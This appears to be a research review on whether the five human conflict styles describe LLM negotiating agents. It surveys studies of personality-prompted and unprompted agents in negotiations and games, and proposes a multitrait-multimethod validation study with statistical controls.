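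The competition's results give some reason to doubt that warmth and dominance match the two concerns in the dual-concern model. In De Dreu's meta-analysis, caring about the other side led to better joint outcomes only when negotiators also resisted yielding, or when their resistance was unknown. If warmth and dominance were good stand-ins for these concerns, the benefit of warmth should grow with dominance. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for this interaction and found no significant one for any outcome. Among completed deals, dominance was associated with less joint value, and warmth made no clear difference.

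GPT-4o-mini may have been too weak to find the trades that would reveal the pattern. Or the warmth scores may have picked up a lot of courtesy, which requires no concessions. An agent that thanks the hotel owner for visiting the plot and then keeps repeating "four million" would score high on both dimensions, even though its behavior counts as competing in the dual-concern model.

### Personality prompts and people in the same dispute

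Kwon and colleagues compared agents with real people, using 248 human role-plays of a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who bought it for a sick nephew, says the seller misrepresented it. The two argue over a refund, the negative reviews they have posted about each other, and apologies. The researchers then had pairs of agents act out the dispute, 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025.

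Kwon and colleagues gave each agent a Big Five personality using three adjectives per trait, strengthened with "very" or softened with "a bit". The profiles followed the distribution of traits among the human participants. The researchers then estimated how a participant's own traits, the partner's traits and the role of buyer or seller affected the final score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Effect of one unit of own agreeableness on score | Gap between roles |
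|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −4.38 | Sellers ahead by 34 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.50 | Buyers ahead by 24 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −4.48 | Buyers ahead by 11 points |
| People | 0.69 (not significant) | Buyers ahead by 6 points |

Agreeableness lowered the scores of all three models, while none of the five traits predicted people's scores. The human result for agreeableness has a *p*-value of 0.68, which implies a 95% interval of about −2.6 to 4.0. If the trait scales are comparable, this interval rules out effects in people as large as GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's, but only barely rules out effects larger than Claude's.

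Agreeable agents may have scored lower partly because of how points were assigned, so their scores don't necessarily show that they gave in. In the human data, agreeable people cared more about getting an apology, so Kwon and colleagues made the apology worth more points to agreeable agents. If two agents got everything they wanted except the apology, and it was worth 20 points to one and 40 to the other, they would score 80 and 60 for the same deal. However, agreeable people had similar priorities, and their scores did not fall.

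Better evidence comes from how the agents replied to each other, though GPT-4o labeled these replies imperfectly. Agreeable GPT-4o mini agents escalated less and de-escalated more, and agreeable Claude agents also escalated less. Agreeable Gemini agents more often answered cooperation with cooperation. These effects were small, between about one and two and a half percentage points per unit of agreeableness, and none of them appeared in people.

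The personality prompts did affect behavior. Models told to be agreeable acted as one might expect agreeable people to act, but the agreeable people in this dispute acted differently. The models' behavior matches what agreeable people report on conflict questionnaires, where they say they compete less. The models may have learned what "agreeable" means from descriptions of agreeable people, which would make them better at acting the way people describe themselves on questionnaires than at simulating how those people actually behave.

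Whether an agent was the buyer or the seller mattered far more than its personality, and the effect ran in opposite directions for GPT-4o mini and Claude. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o mini sellers and Claude buyers could conclude that both were tough negotiators. The prompt also told agents, even those with very disagreeable personalities, to offer a trade-off, such as a concession, whenever they rejected an offer.

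### Angry words and patient conduct

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, an earlier paper from the same research group, published in 2025, compared these 248 disputes with ones simulated by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini (both from April 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent again had a personality drawn from the human distribution. The study compared language, anger and the mix of appeals to interests, rights and power, but did not estimate the effect of each trait.

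Claude had the most human-like mix of appeals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between its conversations and human ones differed by 0.018 from the distance between human conversations. For the other models, that gap was between 0.10 and 0.13. But Claude was furthest from people on anger. An automatic classifier scored its conversations at more than twice the human level of anger, and those of GPT-4.1, the closest model, at about 1.6 times.

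Claude often sounded angry but almost never walked away, whereas Gemini walked away from 53% of disputes. Claude's tone would probably lead a reader to call its style competing, but its persistence would suggest something else. The models' personalities came from the same distribution, so differences this large must come mainly from the models and how they interpreted their prompts. "Very agreeable" may therefore not be the same experimental condition on two different models.

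The models' anger also varied less between conversations than people's did. The personality prompts may have moved the average without reproducing the range of human behaviour. The researchers add that agents sometimes negotiated in ways that didn't match their assigned priorities for each issue. If an agent loses track of those priorities, its concessions reveal little about its personality.

### Telling agents how much to value others

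In the most recent study, from October 2026, Saponara and colleagues prompted models with a preference about payoffs instead of adjectives. They gave eight models social value orientation (SVO) profiles taken from human participants and asked them to choose accordingly. The models ranged from Llama 3.3, released in late 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, released in March and April 2026.

The game with the growing pot is called a "centipede game". The pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each time a player passes. Whoever stops gets 75% of it and the other player gets the rest, so stopping on the first turn gives the first player 30 units and the second player 10. If both players pass and the first player stops on the third turn, the first player gets 90 and the second gets 30. But if the second player stops on the second turn, the first player gets only 20. In one version of the game, passing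 on the sixth and last turn leaves both players with nothing, and in the other it gives each of them half the pot.

Models with more prosocial profiles were generally less likely to stop, but they were slightly more likely to stop on the last turn of the version that ends in nothing, where passing would hurt both players. A model that had simply learned to associate "prosocial" with "pass" would have passed there too. This difference is small and averaged across models, but it is the best sign in these studies that agents can consider consequences when applying an instruction.

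The profiles also made the models play more like 326 human players. The average gap between the models' and people's stopping probabilities shrank by 25% in the version that ends in nothing and by 36% in the other. Many models still largely kept their own way of playing. Even with the profiles, six of the eight models resembled people less in the version that ends in nothing than a player who tossed a coin on every turn would have.

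An SVO profile, like the slider it comes from, doesn't cover how hard to look for a trade or when to avoid a subject, and the game doesn't let the agent do either. Each model also made its choice separately for every turn, with nobody arguing back, so the results don't show whether a prosocial agent would stay prosocial after the hotel owner had rejected its third offer.

A good match with people also doesn't guarantee that the model understood what it was doing. In the version with an even split at the end, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely but passed a test on the rules of the game less than 23% of the time.

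## How do agents behave in conflict when no style is assigned?

Agents can appear to compete or accommodate even when nobody has told them to. In tests from late 2026, the strongest models usually found the best joint deal when the other side was reasonable and gave way when the other side applied pressure. An observer might say they shifted from collaborating to accommodating. However, an agent's role, the first price mentioned and bargaining skill can all create the same impression, and few experiments separate these explanations.

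### A teammate who threatens to leave

The most recent evidence comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, published in November 2026. In its conflict tasks, a model divides resources with a teammate. The researchers assigned no style, but they told the model to aim for the highest combined score, so the tests can't show whether a model would take the other side's score into account without being told to.

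The teammate's lines are scripted, and which one comes next depends on how other language models classify the tested model's last message. The teammate behaves well in the calm version, but in the pressured version it pushes for its own split, uses guilt and threatens to walk away.

The researchers classed five models as frontier: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. These models found the best split in 100% of runs when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, and in 84% with the calm teammate. Under pressure, they met all the success criteria in 14% of runs.

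The 100% follows from the scoring, because the researchers counted a model's results only on tasks it had solved alone. The fall from 84% to 14% is the real finding, but it exaggerates how much worse the deals became. Some criteria concern the model's conduct in the conversation. Under pressure, the frontier models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs and accepted the teammate's split in 81%. They reached the best joint total in 22% of runs, but their agreements were still worth 95% of that total on average.

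The table gives results under pressure for these five models and two others. Joint points are a percentage of the best possible total, and runs without a valid agreement count as zero.

| Model | Met all criteria | Best joint total | Valid agreement | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28% | 36% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 20% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 29% | 99% | 95% |
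| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 17% | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% | 7% | 98% | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 41% | 46% | 94% | 90% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30% | 32% | 71% | 67% |

The benchmark gives one point for full success, half a point for holding firm without it and nothing for giving in. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, has the highest conflict score. The scoring rule implies that it held firm without full success in about 46% of runs, which resembles competing. GPT-6.1 Sol gave in about 79% of the time, which resembles accommodating. This behavior may not reflect a conflict style, because the assigned goal was to earn joint points. Sol earned the most joint points of any model in the comparison and may have been pursuing that goal effectively, while Nemotron earned the fewest and may have been bad at closing deals.

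### A worse deal for both sides

In the camping case, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a 37-point split instead of its own 39-point one. Given each side's share, it is doubtful that this choice was accommodating, although that is the natural label for it.

The two groups had three packages each of food, water and firewood to divide. A package of firewood was worth 5 points to Opus's group and 4 to the other, a package of water was worth 4 to Opus's group and 5 to the other, and a package of food was worth 3 to both. Opus proposed taking all the firewood and leaving the rest. The other group's lead, who had a sick grandfather on the trip, wanted to swap one package of water for one of firewood.

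| | Opus's group | Other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's proposal | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| The other lead's version | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The swap lowered each group's score by a point. Opus pointed out that its own proposal gave the other group 24 points, then agreed to the lead's version if the lead still preferred it. The lead accepted immediately. Accommodating is supposed to serve the other side's interests, but under the game's scoring, Opus's concession served neither group.

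Opus may simply have been careful. Let *p* be the probability that the lead would accept the 39-point split if Opus insisted on it, and suppose a refusal would end the talks. Insisting gives the higher expected total only if

39*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 37, so *p* > 27/29, or about 0.93.

An agent that estimated even a 10% risk of a walkout should therefore have taken the 37 points. The script would have accepted Opus's split if Opus had repeated it, but Opus had no way to determine that.

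GPT-6 Astra gave this kind of reason in a similar task. It had shown the teammate that a better split was worth 42 points, then accepted 40 after a threat to leave, calling it "far better than 10 if we walk away". With those payoffs, holding out for 42 makes sense only if the model is about 94% confident of getting it. Failure was also a real risk in some tasks. Across 18 models, 97% of runs in which the model conceded ended in agreement, compared with 61% of runs in which it held firm without full success. The two groups of runs also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conceding.

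Nemotron held out in the same task and got all 42 points, apparently because of a collaborating style. But it had miscalculated, telling the teammate that the offer was worth 33 and its own split 39. With those figures, holding out requires only 79% confidence, so the mistake may have made holding out look more worthwhile than it was.

### One policy or two styles

A single policy of seeking the highest expected joint total could explain both the calm and the pressured results. A calm teammate gives the model no reason to settle for less, and the frontier models accepted such a teammate's weaker offer in only 6% of runs. When the teammate threatens to leave, a small concession is worth making to reduce the risk of losing the deal. If this is what the models are doing, "collaborating" in one condition and "accommodating" in the other describe two results of one policy, and neither label alone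 covers both the search for a better deal and the concessions. Pruitt's point about feasibility also allows behavior to change in this way while the negotiator's concern for each side stays the same.

Some results fit this policy poorly. In another camping task, the researchers ran Gemini 4 Argon at two reasoning settings, default and high. At the default setting, it asked what the other group valued, held to the best split despite a threat and got 42 points in each of three runs. At the high setting, it correctly guessed the other group's values and proposed the best split in its first message. The other group's lead refused to explain or compromise. Argon then apologised and accepted the lead's opening demand, for a total of 37, although the lead had not yet threatened to leave.

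Argon appears to be accommodating in the transcript, but the payoffs don't fit that style. Based on the item values, the best split would have given Argon's group 15 points and the other group 27. After Argon "gave in", its group had 20 and the other group had 17. A coder who looked only at the payoffs might suspect competing. Argon may have abandoned the search and taken the demand at face value, without working out who benefited.

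More reasoning generally made models give in more. The researchers compared matched runs of the same task at the default and high reasoning settings for six models. In 66 pairs the model gave in only at the high setting, and in 37 only at the default. Changing the reasoning setting could therefore change an agent's apparent style, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

Models that did better on the other parts of the benchmark gave in less often to a calm teammate (a correlation of −0.61) but more often to a pushy one (0.53), so a ranking of models from firm to yielding would depend on the teammate. Rhoades and Carnevale found that people tend to match an opponent's behaviour, which here would have meant pushing back against a pushy teammate. The instruction to maximise the combined score may explain why the models behaved differently.

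The style label can also depend on how much of the transcript the coder reads. Models pushed back at least once in 86% of the runs in which they eventually gave in, so the first half of a transcript might suggest a firmer style than the second.

### Sellers who give way

The camping tasks gave both sides' points equal weight. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026), each agent had its own preferences instead. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, played both roles in the main experiment.

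In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table gives the average value of the agreed deals to each side, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal contract).

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
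| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited, and there is no sign that the seller gained from knowing more. If the two sets of negotiations are treated as independent, the buyer's gain is about 3.3 standard errors and the seller's loss about 1.7, so the loss is less certain.

By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning with more than 70% accuracy. But when agents conceded on the other side's priorities, they seldom gained on their own priorities.

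Sellers gave up more than buyers. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model or interior, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior received almost the same average price as sellers who got their way, a difference of less than $1,000.

An observer would call the sellers accommodating and the buyers competing, but the same model played both, so neither label describes the model as a whole. Its behavior differed by role, as it did in Liang and Xu's supply contracts and in Kwon and colleagues' disputes over a refund. The sellers may accommodate because the model's training text contains many salespeople who try to please customers, or because a seller agent treats a list of the buyer's priorities as requests to fulfil. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

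One of the measures may also exaggerate the difference between roles. It scores an offer by its position in the possible range, so it would count $27,000 as withholding from the buyer but accommodating from the seller. A buyer and a seller that both stayed near a low price would appear to have opposite styles, even if neither had conceded anything.

Lack of skill could also explain the sellers' generosity, since they may have failed to ask for a higher price in return. When the researchers made both agents state an exchange before each offer, informed agents failed to reach a deal in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%. In the researchers' example, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two exchanges interfered with each other. The agents could already state trades, so the skill they lacked seems to be coordinating them over several turns.

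### The first price

In 123 deals for the same type of car, the final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Negotiation researchers call the first price an "anchor" because later offers tend to stay near it.

Anchoring can make the same agent appear accommodating in one negotiation and competing in another. Suppose the hotel owner's agent opens by offering three million for the land. If the final price stays close to that, the landowner's agent looks accommodating. If the landowner's agent had opened at four million and the price had stayed near four, it would have looked competing, though its later concessions might be the same size in both cases.

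The car study didn't assign opening prices at random, so something else could have influenced both the opening and final prices. An agent's strength of preference probably doesn't explain the link, because it was only weakly related to the final price. Researchers who want to separate the effect of a conflict style from the effect of an anchor would at least have to report who opened and at what price.

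### What concession rigidity measures

Tracking every offer should reveal more than the final price. *LLM Rationalis?* (December 2025) does this with a Concession-Rigidity Index. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*).

The offers centre on *d*, and *b* is half the total distance they move. The value of *a* determines how abruptly they move, and *c* determines when. The steepest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|*a*| rounds. In a negotiation of *T* rounds,

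index = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*).

The index measures how concentrated the concessions are in time, not how large they are. If a landowner makes nearly all their concessions within one round out of six, the index is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the concessions are spread over five of the six rounds, it is 0.17. Because *b* doesn't appear in the formula, dropping the price by half a million gives the same index as dropping it by ten thousand if the timing is the same.

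This changes how we should interpret GPT-4.1-mini's low scores. In house sales negotiated in ordinary language, its buyers scored 0.008, compared with 0.64 for human buyers. The median price was $225,000, the lowest the seller could accept, so the buyer typically captured the entire gain. Yet the researchers took the low scores as a sign of over-compliance, and an observer might describe the buyers as "accommodating".

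The buyers' offers also centred on $225,000. A buyer that never moves from that price produces a flat line, which doesn't determine *a*. A score near zero may therefore come from a buyer that hardly conceded. Elsewhere, the researchers describe rigidity as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer. By that definition, a buyer that never moved would score close to 1.

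GPT-4.1-mini also played the sellers who accepted these prices. They look accommodating, but they often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions, which is bad bargaining whatever their attitude to the buyer. The printed prompts from a later part of the study give buyers a target of $225,000, which is exactly the seller's minimum. If the main prompts did the same, the buyers may have made firm opening offers just because they were following the prompt.

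That later part varied each side's bargaining power. When GPT-4.1-mini agents had details of the house and recent sales nearby, the median price was $232,500 whether the seller was in a strong position or desperate to sell. Without the details, it was $225,000 in both cases. In the dual-concern model, good alternatives should raise concern for oneself and make a seller firmer. These sellers would look firm or yielding depending on the information in the prompt rather than their bargaining position.

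### Simple formulas as negotiators

A program with no motives can also appear to have a style. Zhang and colleagues, who tested 13 language models in May 2026, ran three simple formulas against the same simulated opponent. With each offer, one formula conceded 1% of the remaining distance to its limit, another conceded 10%, and the third conceded 30%.

The 30% formula reached a deal in 99.9% of negotiations where one was possible and captured 39% of the available gains. Its offers might look accommodating. The 1% formula barely changed its offers and might look competitive, although it captured only 27% of the gains. Neither formula included any concern for anyone's outcome, so a pattern of concessions can't establish the concern that the dual-concern model uses to define a style.

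The comparison also shows how much skill varies among models. GPT-4o-mini captured 19% of the gains, less than any of the formulas. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached deals more than 99% of the time, but Doubao captured 52% of the gains and Opus 69%. Doubao's smaller share could come from a willingness to leave more for the other side or from weaker bargaining. The two sides negotiated only over a single price, so Doubao could not show concern by finding a trade that helped both sides.

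The differences between models persist when the setting changes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 11 of the models, using the price histories of real products sold on Amazon. The models' ranking by gains stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some results still changed considerably. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 60% of the gains to 49%, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 69% to 71%. The stable ranking could reflect either stable conflict styles or stable differences in skill.

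## What study would show whether the five styles fit AI agents?

A study should measure the five conflict styles by several different methods, because more price negotiations of the same kind wouldn't separate style from skill. If a style is a real property of an agent, researchers should be able to find it with each method and tell it apart from the other four. Campbell and Fiske (1959) explain how to check both in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

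### Four ways to measure a style

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because the score reflects both. A high collaborating score on a rating scale may come from collaborating or from agreeing with everything, and a second rating scale wouldn't separate the two. Ben‐Yoav and Banai used this design on people, but both of their instruments were questionnaires. Johnson and Hall came closer with a questionnaire, written scenarios and a role-play. A study of AI agents could use four methods:

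| Method | What the agent does | Its score on a style |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates statements about how it handles conflict | Average rating of that style's statements |
| Written dilemma | Reads about a dispute and rates five responses to it | Average rating of that style's response |
| Allocation choice | Rates deals that differ in each side's points and in the rounds they take | Average rating of that style's deal |
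| Negotiation record | Bargains over several issues | How often it makes that style's typical move when it has the chance |

The usual Social Value Orientation (SVO) slider is unsuitable for the allocation task because it can't distinguish between collaborating, compromising and avoiding. The deals need to deduct a fixed number of points for every round.

### What the correlations should look like

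The next step is to correlate every score with every other across the models. Five styles and four methods give 20 scores and 190 correlations. Of these, 30 compare the same style across two methods, 40 compare different styles within one method, and 120 compare different styles across different methods. Campbell and Fiske have four requirements:

- Correlations for the same style across methods are clearly above zero and large enough to be interesting.
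- They are higher than the correlations between different styles across methods.
- They are higher than the correlations between different styles within a method.
- The styles relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

The invented matrix below passes. It is cut down to three styles and two methods, the questionnaire (Q) and the negotiation record (N). Bold entries compare the same style across the two methods.

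| | Competing (Q) | Collaborating (Q) | Compromising (Q) | Competing (N) | Collaborating (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating (Q) | 0.10 | | | | |
| Compromising (Q) | −0.15 | 0.25 | | | |
| Competing (N) | **0.55** | 0.05 | −0.10 | | |
| Collaborating (N) | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Compromising (N) | −0.10 | 0.15 | **0.45** | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The lowest bold figure, 0.45, is above every figure that isn't bold. Collaborating and compromising go together a little in both methods, which satisfies the requirement about patterns. This one fails:

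| | Competing (Q) | Collaborating (Q) | Compromising (Q) | Competing (N) | Collaborating (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating (Q) | 0.55 | | | | |
| Compromising (Q) | 0.60 | 0.70 | | | |
| Competing (N) | **0.20** | 0.15 | 0.20 | | |
| Collaborating (N) | 0.25 | **0.20** | 0.25 | 0.45 | |
| Compromising (N) | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A model's collaborating score on the questionnaire predicts its other questionnaire scores much better than it predicts whether the model collaborates. The models might differ mainly in how readily they agree with statements and how active they are in a negotiation. With enough models, a correlation of 0.20 would still be statistically significant, so a paper that reported only the bold figures could present this matrix as support for the styles.

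Human traits often fail these comparisons too. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 traits. The two sources agreed more on the same trait than on unrelated traits in only one case out of 11. Their agreement on a trait was never higher than the correlations between different traits rated by the same source. Campbell and Fiske thought this second failure was probably typical of research on individual differences. If conflict styles in AI agents failed only the second comparison, they would do no worse than many human traits.

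The TKI's five scores always add up to the same number, which would make the matrix too easy to pass. When a method's scores have a fixed total, their covariances with any outside score add up to zero. If the scores also have equal variances, a same-style correlation of 0.20 means the other four correlations average −0.05. The same-style correlation would then exceed the average of the others whenever it was above zero, even if the agents had no distinct styles. The four methods above therefore use ratings, and the negotiation score counts moves per opportunity instead of dividing the turns among the styles.

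### A trial run with assigned styles

A failed matrix could mean that the styles don't fit or that the measures are poor. Researchers can find out which by first running the study on agents instructed to use a particular style. If the measures can't distinguish agents given different styles, they are unlikely to distinguish agents without such instructions.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports a similar exercise with personality. Models played 75 personas, and the researchers measured six facets of personality by three methods. Measurements of the same facet by different methods had an average correlation of 0.73. This correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. It was higher than the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and higher than those between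 different facets measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68% of tests. Respectfulness always met them, but creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are easy to confuse, often did not.

Collaborating and compromising may be a similar pair, since the simulated Chinese mediations succeeded about equally often with either style. A good result in the trial would show that the measures work, but not that models have styles of their own.

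### Controls on the answers

Each questionnaire needs its own conversation, separate from the negotiation, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that answering questions can change what a model does next.

The wording needs to vary as well. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that asking the questions in a different way hardly changed people's results but considerably changed those of four models. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) provides a template, with five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt. A three-part prompt would therefore have 125 versions for every item. A model's score would be its average over a sample of these versions, with the options in both orders.

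Half the statements should be reverse-scored. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* shows how to separate a tendency from a habit of agreeing. If *F* is the average answer to ordinary statements, *R* the average answer to reversed ones and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

tendency = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*.

A model that rates both "I hold my position" and "I give up my position" 4 out of 5 has a tendency score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias score of 1.

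This correction makes a large difference. *F* and *R* should correlate negatively, and across 20,993 people they did, at −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait. Across 56 models, they correlated positively, at +0.61 to +0.81. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. The ROCI-II doesn't allow this correction, so giving it to models unchanged could easily produce the failing matrix.

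### Controls on the negotiations

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had 13 models negotiate cases adapted from business-school courses. Every model met every other model six times in each role, which makes 936 negotiations per case, and they balanced who spoke first. They then estimated each agent's share of the gains from

(own skill − opponent's skill) + advantage of speaking first + advantage of the role.

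A style study could make the same corrections with concessions as the outcome. But it would work better with a fixed set of opponents, because when models negotiate only with each other, one model's record depends on which others the researchers included. Four opponents would cover a good range: one that shares information, one that copies the agent, one that never concedes and one that threatens to leave. Testing 25 models in both roles, with ten repetitions, would require 2,000 negotiations per case.

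Vaccaro and Curhan also want researchers to vary the opponent's personality, because interpersonal theory predicts that dominance in one party encourages submission in the other. If the landowner's agent gives way only to a domineering buyer, the label "accommodating" is too broad.

The study should also give agents a real option to withdraw or postpone. Zhu and colleagues included a site purchase in which no possible deal was better than walking away, and they admitted only models that reliably walked away. This screening makes sense for ranking skill, but in a style study it would exclude the agents most inclined to agree whatever the terms. A style study should keep those agents and record what they do.

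Finally, each agent needs a skill test in which it sees both sides' needs and has to find the best joint deal. Results from agents that can't find it should not count as evidence about collaborating. *PieArena* shows how easily skill could be mistaken for style. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, achieved 80% of the available joint gains, and 90% when the researchers added software that helped them track preferences and plan. Business students averaged 87%. The software assigned no conflict style, but an observer might well have said that the agents had become more collaborative.

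### Too few independent models

With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.75. The lower figure would make a questionnaire nearly useless and the upper one would make it better than most human tests. The calculation uses Fisher's transformation:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with standard error 1 / √(*N* − 3).

For *r* = 0.50, *z* is 0.549, and for *N* = 25 the standard error is 0.213. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from *z* and converting the results back to *r* gives the interval.

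Repeating the questionnaire improves the estimate of each model's average but doesn't add models to the sample. If 25 models each answer 30 times and a researcher treats the 750 runs as separate respondents, the interval shrinks to a falsely precise 0.44 to 0.55. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras gave each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15 in the factor analysis, so that every model counted once.

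Models from the same developer may also share data and training methods. If those among Contreras's 25 models were near-copies of each other, the effective sample would be 17, one for each developer, and the interval for 0.50 would run from 0.03 to 0.79. Contreras repeated the factor analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. Most scales hardly changed, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity scale's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, below the 0.95 that counts as equivalent.

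Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.39–0.59 would take about 220 unrelated models, and that many probably don't exist. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 candidates, but only 13 remained after checks that included removing near-identical variants.

More advanced statistics won't solve this. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn Campbell and Fiske's requirements into formal tests that correct for measurement error, but their example has 18,047 respondents. They also warn that the most complete statistical model of such a matrix often fails to produce a solution, even on data simulated to fit it.

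With a few dozen models, comparing averages is more realistic. The researcher would subtract the average correlation between different styles from the average correlation for the same style, and calculate an interval for the difference by repeatedly resampling whole developers. This could show that the five styles as a group fit AI agents, but it would provide much less evidence about any one style.

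Marsh and colleagues also argue that differences between methods can themselves be findings. If agents collaborate in written dilemmas but compete in negotiations, that gap may be more useful to a landowner than either score.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group. In the definition used by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*,

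*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* is the distribution of the answers *X*, *ξ* is the real strength of the tendency and *g* is the group. Among respondents with equally strong tendencies, people and models should give the same range of answers.

Researchers usually test this with a simpler equation:

answer = *α* + *λ* × tendency + noise.

Suppose a person and a model are equally accommodating, but training makes the model sound more considerate in its answers. The model's *α* is higher, so it gets a higher score for the same tendency. If *λ* is close to zero for models, their answers to the question barely reflect the tendency. If *λ* is equal for people and models, we can compare how scores vary within each group, but comparing averages requires equal *α* too.

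Models have done badly on these tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people. After the reversed statements were rescored to match the ordinary ones, people scored about the same on both, while the models leaned towards agreement by 0.6 points (GPT-4) to 1.5 points (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2). On another questionnaire, none of the models' answers formed the five separate groups that human answers do. These models are old, but 56 newer ones gave similar results on reversed statements.

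Nobody appears to have tested whether the five styles in a conflict questionnaire fit AI agents, and even human data don't always yield five styles. In *The structure of conflict styles in adolescents*, Filsecker, Abs and Roczen (2020) gave secondary school students an adapted ROCI-II, and the answers formed only three groups: collaborating, competing and avoiding. Most of the accommodating statements didn't group as expected, though the three scales worked equally well for boys and girls. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is reasonable to demand, and that an established index of human values fails it across countries.

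If invariance between people and models fails, nobody should compare a model's scores with the TKI's American norms. A family choosing between two agents doesn't need those norms, but it needs the questions to work the same way in both agents. Researchers could check this by giving every model the same hundred or so assigned profiles and estimating *λ* for each question within each model. This would at least show whether an assigned style affects answers to a question equally in each model, although a model's own habits may affect them differently.

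### Adapting old questions or writing new ones

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and build new ones. They compare giving an AI system a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number although the robot has no pulse. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, raise the related question of whether a concept means the same thing for models as for people (construct equivalence). Avoiding may not, since people often put off a quarrel because it is unpleasant, while a model may change the subject for some other reason.

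There are also arguments for adapting human tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) suggests that when these tests fail on models, the problem may be the format rather than the concept. It cites research in which adding detailed scenarios to abstract statements produced sensible relations between traits. Contreras's results also suggest that a new test may not predict behaviour any better.

*Beyond BFI* (2025) reports better results for a new test of optimism and pessimism, whose scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. But both measures concern the emotional tone of language, and Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between similar methods as closer to reliability than to validity. Such agreement is much easier to achieve than predicting concessions from a questionnaire.

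Adapting an existing questionnaire is the better starting point for testing whether the five styles fit AI agents, because a questionnaire that drops the styles can't be used to test them. Researchers could keep the definitions of the styles but replace statements about human situations, such as using one's authority over a subordinate, with statements about offers, deadlines and withdrawal. They could then add statements about other habits of negotiating agents, such as revealing a limit too early, and use factor analysis to group all the statements. This could reveal differences between agents that the five styles don't capture.

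### Better than a record of concessions

Even a style that passes every check may be unnecessary, because a landowner could look up how much an agent conceded in earlier negotiations. Style scores should have to predict the agent's behavior better than that record does.

Suppose past concessions correlate at 0.60 with future ones and the style score correlates at 0.40 with them, which looks respectable. How much the style score adds depends on its correlation with the record, *r*₁₂:

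explained variation = (0.60² + 0.40² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²).

The record alone explains 36% of the variance. Adding the style score raises this to only 36.25% if *r*₁₂ is 0.60, but to 44% if *r*₁₂ is 0.20. Davis and colleagues ran a comparable test with students, using a behaviour-focused questionnaire as the alternative to conflict style.

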